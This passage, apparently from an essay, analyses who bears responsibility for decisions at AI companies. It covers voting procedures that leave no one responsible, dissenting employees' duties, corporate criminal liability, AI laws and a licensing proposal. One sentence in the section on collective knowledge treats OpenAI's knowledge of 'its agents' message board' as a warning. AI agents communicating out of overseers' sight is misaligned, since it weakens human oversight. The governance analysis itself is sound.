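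Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, show that some procedures can leave nobody responsible even if members may vote strategically. For example, suppose a company releases a model that meets all three criteria, rejects one that meets none or only one, and sends a model that meets exactly two to outside experts. Ana, Ben and Chloe each think a model meets two criteria, and each wants the experts to see it. If each thinks every combination of votes from the other two is equally likely, voting yes on two criteria gives the best chance of consulting the experts, about 52 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for voting yes on all three. They all vote yes on two, but they choose different pairs, so each criterion passes with two votes and the experts never see the model, even though no member had a better way to vote.

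Duijf and Van De Putte prove that this can't happen if the decision rule is monotonic, roughly meaning that meeting another criterion can push the decision in only one direction. The rule in the example is not monotonic, because meeting a second criterion brings in the experts and meeting a third removes them. A company could avoid the problem by also letting any reviewer call in the experts.

### Responsibility for different parts of a decision

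Braham and van Hees prove that if a procedure always leaves someone responsible for the outcome, and always makes everyone who is responsible answerable for the same features of it, then the procedure has a dictator. Groups that share power must therefore accept possible gaps, in which no one is responsible for an outcome, or fragmented responsibility, in which different members answer for different features of it.

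Suppose nine directors split their votes between a full release, a limited release and a delay. Four vote for the full release, three for the limited release and two for the delay, so the full release wins. Suppose also that the two who wanted a delay knew it had little chance. They could have voted for the limited release, which would then have won five to four. On Braham and van Hees's account, they share responsibility for the full release, although they were probably the most worried about it. The three who voted for the limited release do not, because they chose the best available way to prevent the full one.

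Braham and van Hees make the same point about people who voted for Ralph Nader in closely contested states in the 2000 American presidential election. They admit that avoiding responsibility for a bad outcome can conflict with voting for what one believes in. This conflict is a reason for a safety board to vote in two stages, first on whether to release the model at all and then on how. The two cautious directors could then oppose any release in the first vote and support the limited release in the second.

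### Hindriks's reply to Pettit

In *Corporate Responsibility and Judgment Aggregation*, Hindriks (2009) questions the claim that a company's responsibility can't be reduced to its members' responsibility. He argues that defenders of this claim pay too little attention to how we blame individuals, and especially to mistakes people make in assessing the reasons for a decision. He also proposes a way to distribute a company's responsibility among its members.

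His criticism matters for the panel. Suppose the release turns out badly because the monitoring fails, as Ana feared. Ben and Chloe opposed the release for other reasons, but they judged the monitoring adequate, and their votes made that the panel's finding. If they read the test results carelessly, they are to blame for the mistake, even though they wanted the right outcome. Ana seems largely innocent. Looking only at who opposed the release would hide this difference between Ana and the other two.

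If Ben and Chloe had good reasons for trusting the monitoring, the case for blaming the company also weakens, because its finding rested on the same reasons. The company may still be at fault for using a procedure that ignored three objections, but people chose that procedure, and we can ask whether they should have known better. Hindriks's criticism does not prove that responsibility can always be divided in this way, but it puts the burden on Pettit's side to find a case in which the members' judgements, their procedure and its designers were all without fault and the company still did wrong.

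### Whether blaming the company protects its managers

Velasquez also had a practical worry that if the public blames the company, people may be satisfied when it pays a fine, and the managers who did wrong may keep their jobs. Shareholders bear the cost of the fine, including many who knew nothing about the wrongdoing. Den Hartogh (2009) poses a related dilemma in the title of *Collective Criminal Responsibility: Unfair or Redundant*. Punishing the company looks redundant if we can already punish the guilty individuals, and unfair if it hurts innocent ones.

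Some evidence supports the worry. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett studied agreements in which American companies avoided a federal conviction, for example by paying a penalty and promising reforms. He found that prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of the cases between 2001 and 2014. Prosecutors may have let guilty managers go because the company had paid. But in some cases they may have found nobody guilty enough to charge, and without the agreement nobody would have paid.

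The Herald case shows the opposite danger. The court had to find a guilty individual before it could convict the company, and neither was convicted. List proposes holding the company and the individuals responsible separately, so that neither can avoid responsibility by blaming the other. Prosecutors would have to be ready to pursue both, and a settlement with the company should not end the investigation of its managers.

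Fines also have to be large enough to matter. A $1 million fine would have been less than 0.001% of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in mid-2026. An executive would probably take a personal penalty or a ban from the industry more seriously.

### What a dissenting employee owes

An employee who thinks a release is wrong can object, refuse to take part, report the danger, resign, or stay and keep working. What she is obliged to do depends on how much harm she expects, how good her evidence is, how directly her work contributes, and what she would lose by acting.

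Objecting is usually the least demanding option for a member who rejects a decision, so she should almost always do it first. She should describe the defect to someone who can act on it. If she only complains to friends at lunch, the decision-maker can honestly claim not to have known. If she has good reason to expect to be fired for objecting, she may have less of a duty to do so, and whoever made honesty dangerous bears more of the responsibility.

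An employee has a duty to refuse when her own part in a decision would be wrong in itself, such as signing a report she believes is false. Allan McDonald refused to sign Thiokol's recommendation to launch Challenger. A more senior manager signed instead and the launch went ahead, but McDonald had not vouched for a decision he thought was wrong, and nobody could later cite his signature as an engineer's approval. An employee whose task is remote from the danger, such as ordering office furniture, has much less reason to refuse it.

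The philosopher Richard De George proposed conditions for going outside the company to report a danger. Employees may do so if the product threatens serious harm, they have told their superior, and they have exhausted the internal channels. They have a duty to do so if they also have evidence that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that going public will prevent the harm. A researcher whose test results show a specific flaw can meet these conditions more easily than one who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast, who may speak out but would rarely have a duty to. Waiting to exhaust internal channels can also be a mistake when the release is tomorrow. The law protects only some of these reports, which affects how much we can ask of employees.

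Resigning ends an employee's contribution, but also her access to information and her chance to influence the next decision. Resigning does more good if she explains her reasons, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic. Someone who depends on the job for her income or visa is not a coward for staying, but staying is easier to defend if she keeps objecting and moves away from the work she thinks is dangerous.

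Directors and executives have a greater duty to act than junior staff because they can do more. A director who loses a vote can ask for the reasons in writing, demand another test or tell the regulator. A director who votes no and then says nothing for two years has made very little use of these powers.

### "Someone worse would replace me"

Employees sometimes stay in a job they have doubts about because they expect a less careful person to take it. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave an example in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a post in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such research, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal. If only the consequences matter, George should apparently accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out something important, because George would have to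 spend his days on a project he deeply rejects.

The argument can be factually correct. In the earlier example of staff turnover, an objector who left had an 85 per cent chance of being replaced by a supporter. But replacing her with a supporter makes a difference only if her opinions affect her work. If she is too frightened to speak and does everything her manager asks, a supporter would do much the same.

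An employee who argues that she should stay because her replacement would be more reckless is claiming to make a difference, so she can't also say that she is too junior to be responsible for anything. A fair check is to write down the changes she expects to bring about in the next year, such as an added test or a delayed release, and show the list to a friend outside the company. If none of them has happened after a year, the argument has probably become an excuse. She should also count the danger her work adds. If her caution prevents one bad release in 200 but her talent brings every release forward by a month, staying could do more harm than good, even if her replacement would be more reckless.

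The replacement argument also fails when many people use it. A company can replace one engineer in a few weeks but could not quickly replace 300. Each of the 300 may be right that resigning alone would achieve nothing, even though all of them together could stop the project. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how powerful a threat to leave together can be, although they used it to bring back their chief executive. Employees should therefore find out how many colleagues share their doubts before concluding that leaving would be pointless.

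### How courts decide what a company knew and intended

American federal law makes a company criminally liable for many offences that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. Some offences require knowledge, and in a large company no single employee might know all the relevant facts. The collective-knowledge doctrine therefore attributes the employees' combined knowledge to the company.

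A federal appeals court applied the doctrine in 1987 to the Bank of New England, which had failed to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. A customer had made each withdrawal with several smaller cheques. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew. The appeals court upheld the conviction. It treated wilfulness as a separate question, and said that the bank's flagrant indifference to its legal duties could be evidence of wilfulness.

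Other courts have been cautious. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, refused to combine the innocent knowledge of different employees to show that a contractor had knowingly made false claims to the government. This caution seems right for offences that require dishonesty, because several people may each know a harmless fact without any of them having a dishonest purpose. Combining employees' knowledge is fairer when the question is whether the company should have acted on a warning. In that sense, OpenAI knew about its agents' message board before July, whether or not its leaders did.

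Australia's federal Criminal Code goes further. Prosecutors can show that a company authorised or permitted an offence by proving that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. "Culture" includes policies, rules and practices. Prosecutors have rarely used these provisions, perhaps because culture is hard to prove.

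The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant proposes a more concrete method, which she calls systems intentionality. She judges a company's intentions by the systems it adopts and keeps. On the Herald, the company's system was that the captain sailed unless someone reported a problem, taking silence to mean that the ship was ready. Bant would treat that system as the company's choice, even if no manager had thought about open doors.

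In 2024 the High Court of Australia upheld findings against a training college that had removed checks on how its sales agents enrolled students, despite knowing some agents might behave badly. Justice Gordon drew on Bant's idea. The court also upheld a finding against an executive involved in the change, so attributing an intention to the company did not protect him.

Systems intentionality works well for cases where an organisation diverges from its members, because a system can produce a result that every member rejects. But it could be too harsh on a company that has only just discovered a flaw, so how long the company kept the system after learning what it did is better evidence than the design alone.

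### What AI laws require

Laws on AI mostly impose duties on companies and leave them to decide which people will carry them out.

| Law | What it requires of the company | What it requires of individuals |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI act | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | No named executive has to answer for the framework, but officers and directors must receive regular updates on anonymous staff reports |
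| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | Penalties fall on the company |
| Illinois's rules on AI in employment | Employers must not use AI in ways that discriminate, and must tell workers when they use it for decisions such as hiring | The duties fall on the employer |
| The EU's AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | A voluntary code asks companies to assign responsibility at every level, including the board |

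The maximum penalties differ greatly. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

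These laws would not necessarily stop a chief executive from overruling a unanimous safety panel. If the company's published framework gives the chief executive the final decision, overruling the panel complies with it, and California can punish the company only if it broke another rule or misled the public. The European code addresses the problem more directly because it covers who is responsible for managing a risk, who oversees that person and whether both have enough resources, but it does not give the panel a veto.

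Other areas of American law hold individual managers to a stricter standard. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, after inspectors twice found signs of rodents in a warehouse. Park had delegated the cleaning, but he had the authority to get the problem fixed. His fine was only $250. An earlier version of New York's bill would have required AI developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. A named executive with Park's kind of duty could not answer a warning by saying it was someone else's job. Such a rule would be unfair if the company did not also give the executive the power to stop a release.

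### A licence to operate

List proposes instead that society require powerful organisations in high-stakes fields to be fit for responsibility before they may operate. To receive a charter or licence, a company would have to show that it has procedures for making moral judgements, obtaining the information it needs and acting on both. List concludes that if the Herald's owners could not meet these conditions, they should never have had permission to run a ferry.

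Under List's three conditions, a company too disorganised to judge its own conduct would not be a fit target for blame, so without a licence requirement it might do better to remain disorganised. The proposal removes this perverse advantage. None of the laws in the table requires a developer to prove its fitness in this way before training a model, although the European code includes some of the same procedures.

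A regulator could ask an AI developer who makes the overall decision on whether to release a model, how a reviewer's objection reaches that person, and who can stop a test after an alarm. It could then trace a few real warnings through the company to check whether they reached the people responsible. Penalties could include restrictions on training or releasing models, which List suggests as a corporate counterpart to taking away a person's liberties.

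A company could pass this test and still be reckless, because being fit for blame does not make it safe. Its executives might receive and understand every warning and still go ahead with a release. The licence would stop them claiming ignorance afterwards, but preventing the release would require safety standards too. Regulators would also have to examine how a company works, since any company can write an impressive procedure. An inspector could have refused the Herald's owners a licence because their standing orders did not mention the doors, but only after reading the orders and noticing the omission.
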